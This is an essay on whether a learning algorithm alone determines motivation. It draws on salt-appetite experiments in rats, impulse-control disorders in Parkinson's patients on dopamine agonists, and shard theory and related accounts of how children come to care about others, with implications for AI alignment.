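Two cases seem to count against the hardware-independence premise, which is that the algorithm alone determines what a system is motivated to do. Rats that had always avoided a signal for very salty water approached it as soon as their bodies ran short of salt. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine.

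### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with three retractable metal levers. When the first lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, salt water flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats rarely choose to drink anything that salty. The second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and sugar water followed. The third predicted nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

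After at least 50 pairings of the levers with the liquids, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, they approached, sniffed and gnawed it within seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

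The rats could not have learned from experience that salt now tasted good, because they had not tasted it while salt-deprived. When they tasted it later that day, they mostly licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as they did for sugar, and showed less than half as much disgust as before. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever had lost much of its attraction, though they had not tasted the strong solution again.

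Twelve rats is a small sample. The rats had also learned to approach a lever for sugar, which may have made it easier for them to treat another lever as attractive. But a general interest in levers would have drawn them to the third one as well.

Robinson and Berridge note, however, that in some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. They suggest that the presence of a distinctive cue, such as the lever, explains the difference. So even in one animal, a bodily change can alter one kind of motivation immediately and another only after new experience.

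### What a stored value predicts

The temporal-difference learner described above keeps a single number for each state and changes it only after a prediction error. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) gives an example whose numbers fit the salt lever. If the salt water is worth −1.3 to a healthy rat, and each pairing closes about 28% of the gap between the lever's value and the salt's, then the lever's value is −1.25 after ten pairings.

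Now the rat becomes short of salt and sees the lever. The stored value is still −1.25, so the rat should keep away. If no salt follows, the error is positive, because nothing is better than something nasty. The value rises to −0.90 after the lever appears once without salt, and to −0.04 after ten times. It approaches zero but never becomes positive, so the rat might stop avoiding the lever but would have no reason to seek it out.

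If salt water does follow the lever, the learner can correct the lever's value, but only slowly. Suppose the salt water is now worth +0.31. The lever's value would be −0.81 after one taste and would not rise above zero until the fifth. The real rats approached the lever before the first of these tastes.

### Letting need change the reward

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the stored value of a cue from its incentive salience, which is how strongly the cue attracts an animal at a given moment. They compute incentive salience by adjusting the reward for the current state of the body:

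incentive salience = adjusted reward + γV(next state)

The adjusted reward is either κr or r + log κ, where r is the reward the animal learned and κ (kappa) represents the state of its body or brain. If that state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and both formulas give r. Appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

Multiplication works when something good becomes better, as food does when an animal is hungry. But it cannot explain the salt lever, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one gives a negative number. If κ were 5, the rat would find the lever five times as repulsive.

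A negative multiplier would correct the sign but reverse the order of preference. If three drinks were worth 3, 2 and 1, multiplying by −1 would make the best drink the worst. Zhang and colleagues observe that when something makes a whole group of tastes unpleasant, the former favourite is often the least unpleasant. Addition preserves the order, so they use it for cases where the value changes sign.

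| Account | Value of the salt lever when a salt-deprived rat first sees it | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value only | −1.25 | Avoids the lever |
| Multiply by κ = 5 | −6.27 | Avoids it more strongly |
| Add log κ, about 1.61 | +0.36 | Approaches it |

The additive version fits the reversal partly because Zhang and colleagues chose it for that purpose. They also had evidence from brain recordings in an earlier experiment, where rats had learned that one tone came before strong salt water and another before sugar water. Cells in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that carries reward signals, fired strongly only for the sugar tone. When the rats became short of salt, the cells fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted salt in that state.

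A larger gap in the model is how κ affects only the salt lever. The stored value of −1.25 contains no information about what was unpleasant. A lever that came before a bitter liquid might have the same value, and adding 1.61 to it would make a salt-deprived rat seek the bitter liquid. So the rat must also remember which taste the lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge describe such a memory, in which saltiness is stored separately from how bad it was. Zhang and colleagues assume a different κ for each appetite but don't explain how each is applied to the right cue.

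Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simple way to do this. Their learner keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, learns each of them by the temporal-difference rule, and combines them according to current needs:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here V₁ might be the amount of salt the animal expects and V₂ the amount of sugar, while m₁ and m₂ are how much it currently wants each. Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the sugar lever one unit of sugar. For a healthy rat, with m₁ at −1 and m₂ at 1, the salt lever is worth −1 and the sugar lever 1. If a shortage of salt changes m₁ to 1, the salt lever is immediately worth 1, and the sugar lever is still worth 1.

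While the weights stay constant, this learner arrives at exactly the same values as an ordinary temporal-difference learner, so no amount of data from healthy rats alone could show which of the two algorithms the rats use.

The experiment doesn't establish that rats use this algorithm, because they might instead plan, by remembering that the lever leads to salt and working out what salt is worth to them now. Zhang and colleagues think planning fits less well with other experiments, in which cues made rats press a lever for sugar but the effect faded as soon as the cue disappeared. A planner that had worked out a goal's value would have no obvious reason to forget it so quickly. Millidge and colleagues add that planning takes more computation and probably depends on the cortex, whereas fruit flies have no cortex and still adjust their behaviour to what their bodies need. These are reasons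 to look for a simpler algorithm, but they don't rule out planning.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes another approach, giving a reward learner a measure of how far the body is from its proper balance. If reward is whatever reduces that distance, the change of sign needs no special rule. A drink containing 4 units of sodium is a gain for a rat that is 10 units short, because it reduces the distance to 6, but a loss for a rat already in balance, because it increases the distance from 0 to 4. This explains why salt is worth having at some times and not others, which is a kind of explanation Marr assigned to the computational level. On this view, the stored-value account was wrong about the problem the rat solves as well as the algorithm it uses, because it treated the reward function as fixed.

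### Gambling and shopping on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells and makes it hard to move. The main treatments are levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early study of how common this is in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they randomly selected 3,090 patients at movement-disorder clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about the four behaviours. A drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reported these rates when the team first presented its results at a conference:

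| Current disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The odds of having at least one disorder were 2.72 times as high among patients on an agonist as among those not on one. Nearly everyone in the study was taking levodopa, an agonist or both, so the patients in the second column were mostly on levodopa alone, and their results are little evidence about untreated patients.

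This cross-sectional study examined people at a single time, so it cannot show whether the gambling began before or after the drug. Doctors may also choose agonists for patients who were already more at risk. This is plausible because *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsive behaviours had developed Parkinson's younger and more often had a history of such problems.

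Other evidence makes it much more likely that the drugs are a cause. In the Spanish study, the risk rose with the dose of agonist. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 agonist users and 6.9% of 217 other patients, as reported in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*. The rate among users increased over the next two years. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, many of them on agonists, and about 45% developed a disorder within five years, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. Doctors have also reported that the behaviour goes away when patients stop or reduce the drug, according to Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie's *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2013).

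An experiment on healthy volunteers can show the drug's effects apart from those of the disease. In a double-blind trial, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008), in *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, found that healthy volunteers made riskier choices in a lottery after taking the agonist pramipexole than after a placebo. Yet the drug weakened the response of reward regions in their brains to large unexpected wins. Riba and colleagues propose that patients gamble in search of wins big enough to overcome this weakened response.

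### Learning from gains and losses

Patients' medication may also affect what they learn from good and bad results. For *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly tested 30 patients with Parkinson's and 19 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability.

*Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* describes the task. Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar Japanese characters and then saw whether they were correct. In the first pair, A was correct 80% of the time and B 20%. The other two pairs were split 70–30 and 60–40. Someone who always picks A over B may have learned that A is good or that B is bad. To find out which, the researchers later paired A and B separately with the other characters. People who had learned mainly from being right would be better at choosing A, and people who had learned mainly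 from being wrong would be better at avoiding B.

Parkinson's patients on medication learned better from being right, while those off it learned better from being wrong. Frank and colleagues had expected this from their model of the brain. In the basal ganglia, which help select actions, a "Go" pathway favours an action and a "NoGo" pathway holds it back. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility* explains, bursts of dopamine after unexpected rewards strengthen the Go pathway, and dips after unexpected punishments strengthen the NoGo pathway. Without medication, patients have too little dopamine for strong bursts. Medication supplies more, but it may also fill in the dips.

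Later evidence is mixed. *A network model of basal ganglia for understanding the roles of dopamine* describes an experiment by Bodi and colleagues that found much the same pattern in a game with gains and losses of 25 points. But the experiment compared patients who had never taken medication with others who had recently started, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* pooled four studies that tested the same patients on and off medication, and found no clear difference in how well they learned overall. Four studies may be too few to detect a difference, and an overall score could miss the effect if medication improves learning from gains and worsens learning from losses.

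Learning more from wins than from losses could also explain the gambling, but so could valuing each win more. A bet that wins €1 four times in ten and loses €1 six times in ten loses 20 cents on average. A learner that adjusts equally to wins and losses will eventually value it at about −0.20. If the learner adjusts three times as much to wins, the value settles around +0.33, and the bet looks worth taking. The bet also looks worth taking if the learning rates are equal but each win counts double, because its value is then 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.20.

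The two explanations make different predictions, because a changed learning rate affects behaviour only through new wins and losses, whereas a changed reward scale can affect choices about things the person already understands. *Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease* tested patients who had been told in advance what each action would lead to, so they had nothing to learn. More impulsive patients still showed a stronger bias toward reward, and treatments for Parkinson's were associated with changes in that bias. This suggests that learning rates are not the whole explanation. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) interprets the disorders as a change in how patients weigh possible gains against possible losses, but describes its model of how the drugs cause this change as incomplete.

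### Hardware or a quantity in the algorithm

Critics of the reply can say that these cases show implementation shaping motivation. The rats' training had taught them to avoid the lever, and it was over before the injections. Only their bodies had changed since. Similarly, a patient may want to gamble while taking a drug and stop wanting to when a doctor lowers the dose.

The anatomy of the disease may help explain who is affected. *Dopamine Replacement Therapy, Learning and Reward Prediction in Parkinson's Disease* describes an "overdose theory", which holds that early Parkinson's damages the dopamine pathway for movement much more than the pathway for reward. A dose large enough to help someone move may then give the reward regions too much dopamine, because they already had nearly enough. Nothing in a reward-learning algorithm explains why one pathway should deteriorate before the other.

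Defenders can answer that each physical change affects motivation only by altering a quantity in the algorithm. Salt deficiency changes the weight on salt, and a dopamine agonist changes the scale of rewards or the balance between learning from gains and from losses. Any other physical cause that changed the same quantity by the same amount would have the same effect on what the animal or person wants.

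Some of the evidence fits this defence. Millidge and colleagues describe two circuits that could run their algorithm, one in which each dopamine cell handles a single kind of reward and one in which cells handle mixtures. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine cells from one monkey and found that some responded more to signals for juice and others more to signals for banana. Nineteen cells are too few to settle which circuit the brain uses, but an animal with either circuit would approach the salt lever.

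The brain region that looks most important, the nucleus accumbens, may also be less essential than it seems. When Robinson and Berridge showed the salt lever to other salt-deprived rats, a marker of recent cell activity was 1,700% higher in part of the nucleus accumbens than in healthy rats that did not see the lever. Yet *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. That result may not apply to rats' attraction to a learned cue such as the lever, but it is a reason not to equate the motive with dopamine's action in one part of the brain.

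The defence works best for the rats. The hormones that signal a sodium shortage carry information about the body to receptors in the brain, so one can treat them as an input to the algorithm, much as prices are an input to Marr's cash register. A register gives different totals for different prices, but that does not show that its gears determine what it computes. Putnam's account of hunger also allowed for such inputs.

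The Parkinson's case is harder for the defence. A dopamine agonist acts on the machinery that registers value, without giving the brain any information that money has become more valuable. Its effect is like that of a worn gear that makes a cash register count some items twice. We could describe the faulty cash register exactly, as following a slightly different procedure, but nobody could have worked out that procedure from the rules of addition. Someone would have had to look at the gear or notice the wrong totals.

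A reward scale also leaves much of the case unexplained. In Weintraub's study, 83% of the patients taking agonists had none of the four disorders, and those who had one might gamble, shop or overeat. Turning up all rewards equally would not explain which of these a patient came to crave. That presumably depends on the patient's history and circumstances, and on how the drug affects their brain.

### What the defence costs

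The defence could be made to fit almost any case, because whenever a drug or injury changed what someone wanted, a defender could add a quantity to the algorithm and say that the drug or injury had changed it. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol, κ, for salt deficiency and for the effects of amphetamine, but they add log κ in the first case and multiply by κ in the second. A defender could attribute gambling in patients taking agonists to a stronger response to reward or, following Riba and colleagues, to a weaker one. Love's complaint about theories that begin with the problem applies here too.

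To avoid this, defenders have to name the quantity and then test it on evidence they did not use to choose it. Separate values for salt and sugar meet this standard reasonably well. They explain why the rats' interest in the sugar lever stayed the same and why the salt lever lost its appeal when sodium levels recovered. Millidge and colleagues also expected, based on these separate values, that dopamine cells would differ in which rewards they respond to. No quantity has yet done as well for compulsive gambling.

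Without knowledge of the biology, researchers may also have trouble finding the right algorithm. A theorist who knew only how healthy rats learn would have had good reason to choose the ordinary temporal-difference rule and no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Robinson and Berridge knew to test a sodium shortage because physiologists had already studied how the body regulates salt. Frank and colleagues expected medication to have opposite effects on learning from gains and learning from losses because of what they knew about two pathways in the basal ganglia. A researcher without that knowledge might have measured overall learning, found little difference between patients on and off medication, and concluded that the drugs did not affect learning.

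A defender can accept this history and still hold that the premise is true, because the premise is about what determines motivation, not how people discover it. The decisive evidence from the rats was also behavioural. Once the researchers knew which bodily state to change, they could learn what they needed about the lever by watching the rats. But the computational-level reply is supposed to let alignment researchers set hardware aside. Researchers who had set it aside here would have settled on an algorithm that fitted the training data but failed as soon as the animal's body changed.

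The reply therefore needs more than a shared learning rule. Suppose a program uses the ordinary temporal-difference rule, with one stored value per state, and a rat uses the same rule with a separate value for each kind of reward. As long as their needs don't change, they will learn the same values and make the same choices. If salt then becomes useful to both, the rat will go to the lever, but the program will keep away until it has been rewarded there several times.

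## How children come to care about other people

A rat has receptors that detect salt, but a child has nothing comparable for detecting a friend. Suppose four-year-old Nina comforts her friend Sam when he falls off a swing, and is upset when her mother mentions that he is ill at home. Her genes contain no information about Sam, and she cannot see or hear him when she gets this news, so her concern depends on having learned who he is and what being ill means.

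Several alignment researchers have tried to explain how children develop concern for others, hoping to produce something like it in a machine. Turner and Pope argue that human development is the only observed process that reliably produces intelligent beings who care about things in the world and, at least sometimes, about each other. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and Beren Millidge, one of the researchers behind the separate-values model of the salt-deprived rats, each have their own account. They agree on much about how the brain learns, but disagree about how far a child's concern depends on rewards that evolution built in, and therefore about what an AI system without those rewards would lack.

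### Shard theory

Turner and Pope proposed shard theory in 2022. It starts from three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, begins with mostly random local connections. Genes set its large-scale layout, but experience determines what its circuits come to do.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will sense or think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. This is called self-supervised learning, because the data themselves supply the right answer, as they do in next-token prediction. It gives the child a world model, which is a learned picture of what exists and what leads to what.
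- Genes specify some fairly simple circuits that produce reward. The brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward, which makes them more likely in similar situations.

Their main example is a baby who comes to want juice:

1. The baby reaches for a pouch of juice in front of her and drinks. An innate circuit responds to sugar when she is hungry, and the reward makes her more likely to reach for a pouch she can see.
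2. Later, her world model can represent a pouch that is behind her. She happens to turn around, sees the pouch and drinks. This makes her more likely to turn around when she believes there is juice behind her.
3. She builds up many habits of this kind, including simple plans. They all push her toward juice in situations like those in which she got it before.

Turner and Pope define a value as an influence on decisions that is activated by certain situations, so even a liking for juice would count. A shard is a set of these influences that grew out of similar rewards.

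On this account, the baby comes to want juice, although the reward trained her, because her thoughts just before the reward were about juice and those thoughts grew stronger. Turner and Pope use this to explain why most people would refuse an electrode that stimulated their reward circuits directly. Someone who likes juice can foresee that she would drink less of it with the electrode. Turner and Pope accept that some people also come to value pleasure for its own sake.

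Nina's concern for Sam would develop similarly. Turner and Pope suggest that genes might build one circuit that rewards a child for seeing a smile and another that draws attention to things with large eyes. When Nina shares a toy, Sam smiles, and the reward strengthens the thoughts about Sam and what he likes that led her to share. Because these influences grew during face-to-face play, they should be strongest when Sam is in front of her. Nina should rush to comfort him when he falls, react less to news that he is ill at home, and less still to news of a sick child she has never met. Turner and Pope think this is why most adults would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

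That explanation fits, but the smile circuit is a guess, and other theories also predict that people will favour those nearby. Turner and Pope do say what their theory could not explain, such as people becoming timid near tall sunflowers, which no past reward would account for. This is a weak test, since hardly any theory predicts such timidity. Real cases are harder for the theory to explain. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, the answer was "I don't know", followed by some speculation about imitation and the fear of ending up alone.

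Another reader brought up the salt-deprived rats, and mothers who groom their first newborn at once although they have never done it before. A defender of the theory conceded that both cases fit hard-coded motives better than learning from past rewards. The salt lever had only come before something unpleasant, so under the theory a rat should have no shard that favours it.

### Why genes cannot refer to friends

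Turner also has an argument for why the innate rewards must be simple. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees, and plan to reward it whenever it believes that there are more of them. The trained network will probably represent trees somehow. But before training, nobody knows which of its units will do so, and therefore nobody can write the code that reads the belief. Turner argues that genes face the same difficulty with a brain. For Nina, the argument would go as follows:

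1. To reward her directly for a kind thought about a friend, an innate circuit would have to detect that thought.
2. The thought uses concepts that she has learned, and she stores them in a cortex whose local connections began at random.
3. Genes therefore cannot specify in advance which cells will represent a friend.
4. So they cannot specify a circuit that responds to those cells and no others.

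Genes can specify a circuit that takes its signals from the eye, because the nerve cells of the retina end up in predictable places. Such a circuit could crudely detect faces or smiles.

Perhaps everyone's concept of a person forms in roughly the same part of the cortex, and genes could build a circuit that reads activity there. Turner doubts this because the cortex is organised very differently in people who have been blind from birth. The circuit would read from the wrong place in their brains, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on it.

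In 2022 Turner put the chance that evolution had found some way around the difficulty below 4%. By October 2024 he had raised it to 30% because of a new training method called gradient routing, which gives engineers rough control over where in a network something is learned. Genes might do something similar in the cortex, though he does not claim to know that they do.

People come to care about their friends even though their innate rewards cannot refer to friends. If the argument is right, a learner can therefore come to care about something that its reward function does not refer to. This gives alignment researchers some reason for hope, because programmers may not need to define "human welfare" in code before they can build a system that values it. But researchers cannot learn from the argument which simple rewards would work. Sam's smile goes along with his being happy, liking Nina, and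 letting her have the next turn on the swing, and Nina could have come to care mainly about any of these.

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Turner and Pope took much of their picture of the brain from Byrnes, who says more than they do about the part that does not learn from scratch. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and drives and sends rewards to the learning subsystem.

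The steering subsystem does its own rough processing of sensory input. In a mouse, part of the brainstem detects a growing dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise birds, but its genes could not specify in advance which cells would do so.

Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, even though her steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link such concepts to the steering subsystem. Each is part of the learning subsystem and learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal that the person is about to cry, get goosebumps or run away. There may be hundreds or thousands of them.

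A toy version with two inputs shows how an assessor could work. One input is active when Nina thinks about Sam, and the other when she thinks about the playground. The assessor predicts an innate signal of pleasure, worth 1, that Sam's smiles set off. Its prediction is the sum of the weights on the active inputs. Both weights start at 0, and after each event the assessor changes the weight on each active input by half of its prediction error.

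| Event | Innate signal | Prediction | Weight on Sam afterwards | Weight on playground afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam smiles at the playground | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nina is at the playground alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sam smiles at Nina's house | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nina is at the playground alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

After four events, the assessor responds strongly to the thought of Sam and weakly to the playground. If its output can trigger the innate reaction, then hearing that Sam is coming to tea will please Nina before she sees him. Her genes did not need to specify which cells would represent Sam, because a learning process found them. Turner's argument rules out a direct connection between an innate circuit and a learned concept, but not this indirect one.

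The same mechanism could explain why people laugh at jokes. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit makes babies laugh when they detect slight danger but are otherwise safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learned to predict this reaction could extend it to the social awkwardness and surprises that adults find funny.

Nina's pleasure in Sam's company still falls short of minding that he is ill. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how a brain might produce compassion:

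1. Innate detectors respond to a human face, voice or way of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person".
2. Learned predictors come to switch on the same signal when the other person is absent, for example when Nina hears Sam's name.
3. The signal briefly draws her attention away from how her own body feels.
4. For that moment, any feeling that her cortex represents is her idea of what Sam feels. The steering subsystem can therefore treat it as his.
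5. If she likes Sam, his pleasure is rewarding to her and his pain is unpleasant. If she hated him, it would be the other way round.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them, so the pleasure they find rewarding is often the other person's pleasure at thinking about them.

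He is very confident about the first two steps, fairly confident about the next two, and considers the last new and speculative. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for and are not complete or accurate descriptions.

Asterisk reports some evidence for the general division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many specific instructions there and a more general learning device elsewhere. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. These findings make it likely that innate circuits influence social motives, but they do not show that Thought Assessors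 exist or that human compassion works as Byrnes describes.

### Different rewards make different problems

Byrnes thinks people and squirrels learn with roughly similar algorithms but end up wanting different things mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. For instance, a person might get an innate reward for gaining status, and a squirrel for burying nuts. Similarly, a single algorithm can learn either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

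If he is right, the same-problem premise fails for a child and most AI systems. For a system that learns from reward, the reward function is a large part of what defines the problem, because it determines what counts as success. If Nina's reward function responds to other people's smiles and a program's responds only to points in a game, they have different problems. They could still share a learning rule, as the dopamine recordings suggest brains and some programs do. But the computational-level reply would fail at its first premise, whether or not hardware matters.

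Nina, the program and the squirrel all solve the problem of getting as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is. A defender could answer that Nina and the program are alike in this way, but we can't use so loose a description to predict which of the three will care about a friend.

Byrnes supports his view with MuZero, a DeepMind AI program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would keep making random moves and would never develop a concern for justice. He concludes that all human desires, including compassion, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. Turner and Pope could accept everything he says about MuZero, because the example shows that a learner of this type needs some reward, but not that concern for others requires a reward that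 evolution designed for that purpose.

A better argument for innate social rewards comes from people Byrnes calls high-functioning sociopaths. They can hold down demanding jobs and correctly answer questions about what is honourable or fair, but these considerations do not motivate them. They grew up in the same societies as everyone else, which counts against the view that people become considerate simply because those around them reward good behaviour and punish bad. However, Byrnes relies partly on having known a few such people well, and we cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether the difference lies in their innate rewards or in some other part of the brain.

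He thinks any generally intelligent system probably needs some drives, at least early on, such as curiosity, because a learner that never explored would not learn much. It could do without others, such as love, guilt and a sense of fairness. An AI would have these only if its designers worked out how they operate and chose to include them, and the designers might instead give it a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

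Byrnes thinks that raising an AI in a loving family would not solve this problem. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but children who grow up and move to a distant city often adopt whatever habits and beliefs suit them better there. He expects that an AI that kept learning would likewise settle into the behaviour its reward function favoured in the real world, however it was raised.

Programmers could try to make the same-problem premise true by giving a machine human-like social rewards, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what code to write. He wants more people to study how to design reward functions, since researchers have worked much more on how to maximise them than on what they should contain.

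### What twin studies show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that Turner and Pope leave too little for genes to do. He calls shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view, meaning that it attributes most of what people value to experience. His evidence is about heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with differences in their genes:

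heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their genes. Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. He says that political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable, and that growing up in the same family often makes little difference to them. In one study, children's helpful behaviour became more heritable between the ages of two and seven. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and everything else came from learning, heritability should fall as children grow older.

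Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes affect values, not how much. His rough guess was that genes account for half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Mathematical ability, for example, is heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have encoded any mathematics in the genome, because our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how fast some regions of the cortex learn, or how their cells first connect.

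Heritability cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a genetic difference makes a friend's smile worth 0.8 to some children and 1.2 to others, and all the children have the same experiences. If they learn by the temporal-difference rule, they will come to value a friend's company at 0.8 or 1.2. All of the variation is genetic, so the heritability is 1, although every child initially valued a friend's company at 0 and no gene refers to friends. Now suppose instead that genes wire the same concern for friends into every child, and only upbringing makes some children more caring than others. The heritability is then 0, although the concern is innate.

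Byrnes thinks heritability rises with age because people have more chances over time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards. A girl may have innate rewards that would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but if she has had a sheltered childhood, she will not have heard of it. As an adult she has met more people and read more, so she is more likely to have come across it. On this view, people with similar innate rewards should become more alike as they age.

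Miller also rejects Turner's argument about the genome. He points out that genes build hearts and spines without needing to locate anything in a finished body, and that evolution has equipped many animals to avoid predators. If we cannot imagine how genes could produce a fear of death, he says, that may only show the limits of our imagination. Turner agrees that evolution has favoured people who avoid dying, but he is asking how a growing brain acquires the fear. The desire for banknotes, unlike blinking, is not present at birth, so it must develop by a less direct route. Turner seems right that how a brain develops a fear is a separate question from why evolution favoured it. Miller's warning is still fair, and Thought Assessors are an example of a route that someone might not have imagined.

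Brain scans also show genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex. Miller takes this to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out random, but Turner and Pope assume only that its local connections are random. Engineers often decide which layers of an artificial neural network connect to which, then set every weight at random before training. Two such networks can differ in design before either has learned anything, just as two people's brains can differ because of their genes.

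Part of the disagreement is about how simple the innate rewards are. Turner and Pope call them crude, while Byrnes thinks describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. This matters in practice because programmers might find a few crude rewards by trial and error, but they are unlikely to reproduce thousands of lines of code that no one has read.

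Miller's evidence makes the absence of human rewards in a machine look more serious. If small genetic differences between people lead to noticeable differences in what they value, leaving out all the innate rewards would presumably have a larger effect, though twin studies cannot show this directly because everyone in them has a human steering subsystem. Miller adds that genes need not encode information that every child is bound to come across. Normal development may depend on babies having people to look after them, much as normal lung growth depends on air. A network in training may lack these surroundings as well as the rewards.

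### Learning to be a friend from language

Byrnes thinks today's language models don't learn as brains do, and he calls them and systems that learn from reward "profoundly different algorithm classes". A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting what people write, and it then produces the same sort of text. If it predicts a kind reply to a sad message, it will, other things being equal, write one, though nothing has rewarded it for kindness. Children don't imitate in this automatic way. If Nina predicts that another child is about to hit Sam, the prediction doesn't make her hit him too. The argument from MuZero therefore doesn't apply to language models.

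Byrnes thinks this helps explain why chatbots usually follow instructions sensibly, and he warns against expecting the same from future systems that learn mainly from reward. He expects researchers to build such systems eventually, because he doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. Many AI researchers disagree. According to Asterisk, if large enough language models don't need brain-like learning, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. But language models increasingly learn from reward as well as text, and the more they do, the more his argument about reward functions applies to them.

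Millidge gives language a larger role in his account of human values. He thinks values are mainly concepts that people learn from language and culture and store in the cortex as a web of associations. Innate rewards make some of these concepts more attractive than others, but only loosely determine them. A very hungry person plans how to get food, but once people have enough food, warmth and safety, innate rewards give them little guidance, and they turn to goals that come from their world model. Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning, to a program that has learned which prompts to give a language model.

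On this view, Nina learns from stories and her parents that friends look after each other when they are ill. She hears adults praise children who do this, copies them, and comes to think of herself as a good friend. The idea comes from other people, though her pleasure in Sam's smile helps her connect it with what she does.

Millidge's account can explain why people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book, without any obvious new reward. Turner and Pope say their own account omits what people learn through imitation, culture and moral reflection. But Millidge's account has trouble explaining concern that does not depend on language. Rodents look after their young, and researchers have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control this behaviour. Millidge does not deny that there are innate rewards and could attribute such behaviour to them, but then innate rewards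 may matter more to human friendship than he suggests. He describes much of his account as highly speculative.

### A network without the innate rewards

The three accounts lead to different expectations about a network that has none of a child's innate rewards. The last column is partly extrapolation, because Turner and Pope put off discussing AI when they set out their theory, and Millidge's account is about people.

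| Account | Why Nina cares about Sam | What to expect of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Pope | Rewards such as smiles strengthened her thoughts about him | It will care about whatever it was thinking of when its own rewards came, which could include people |
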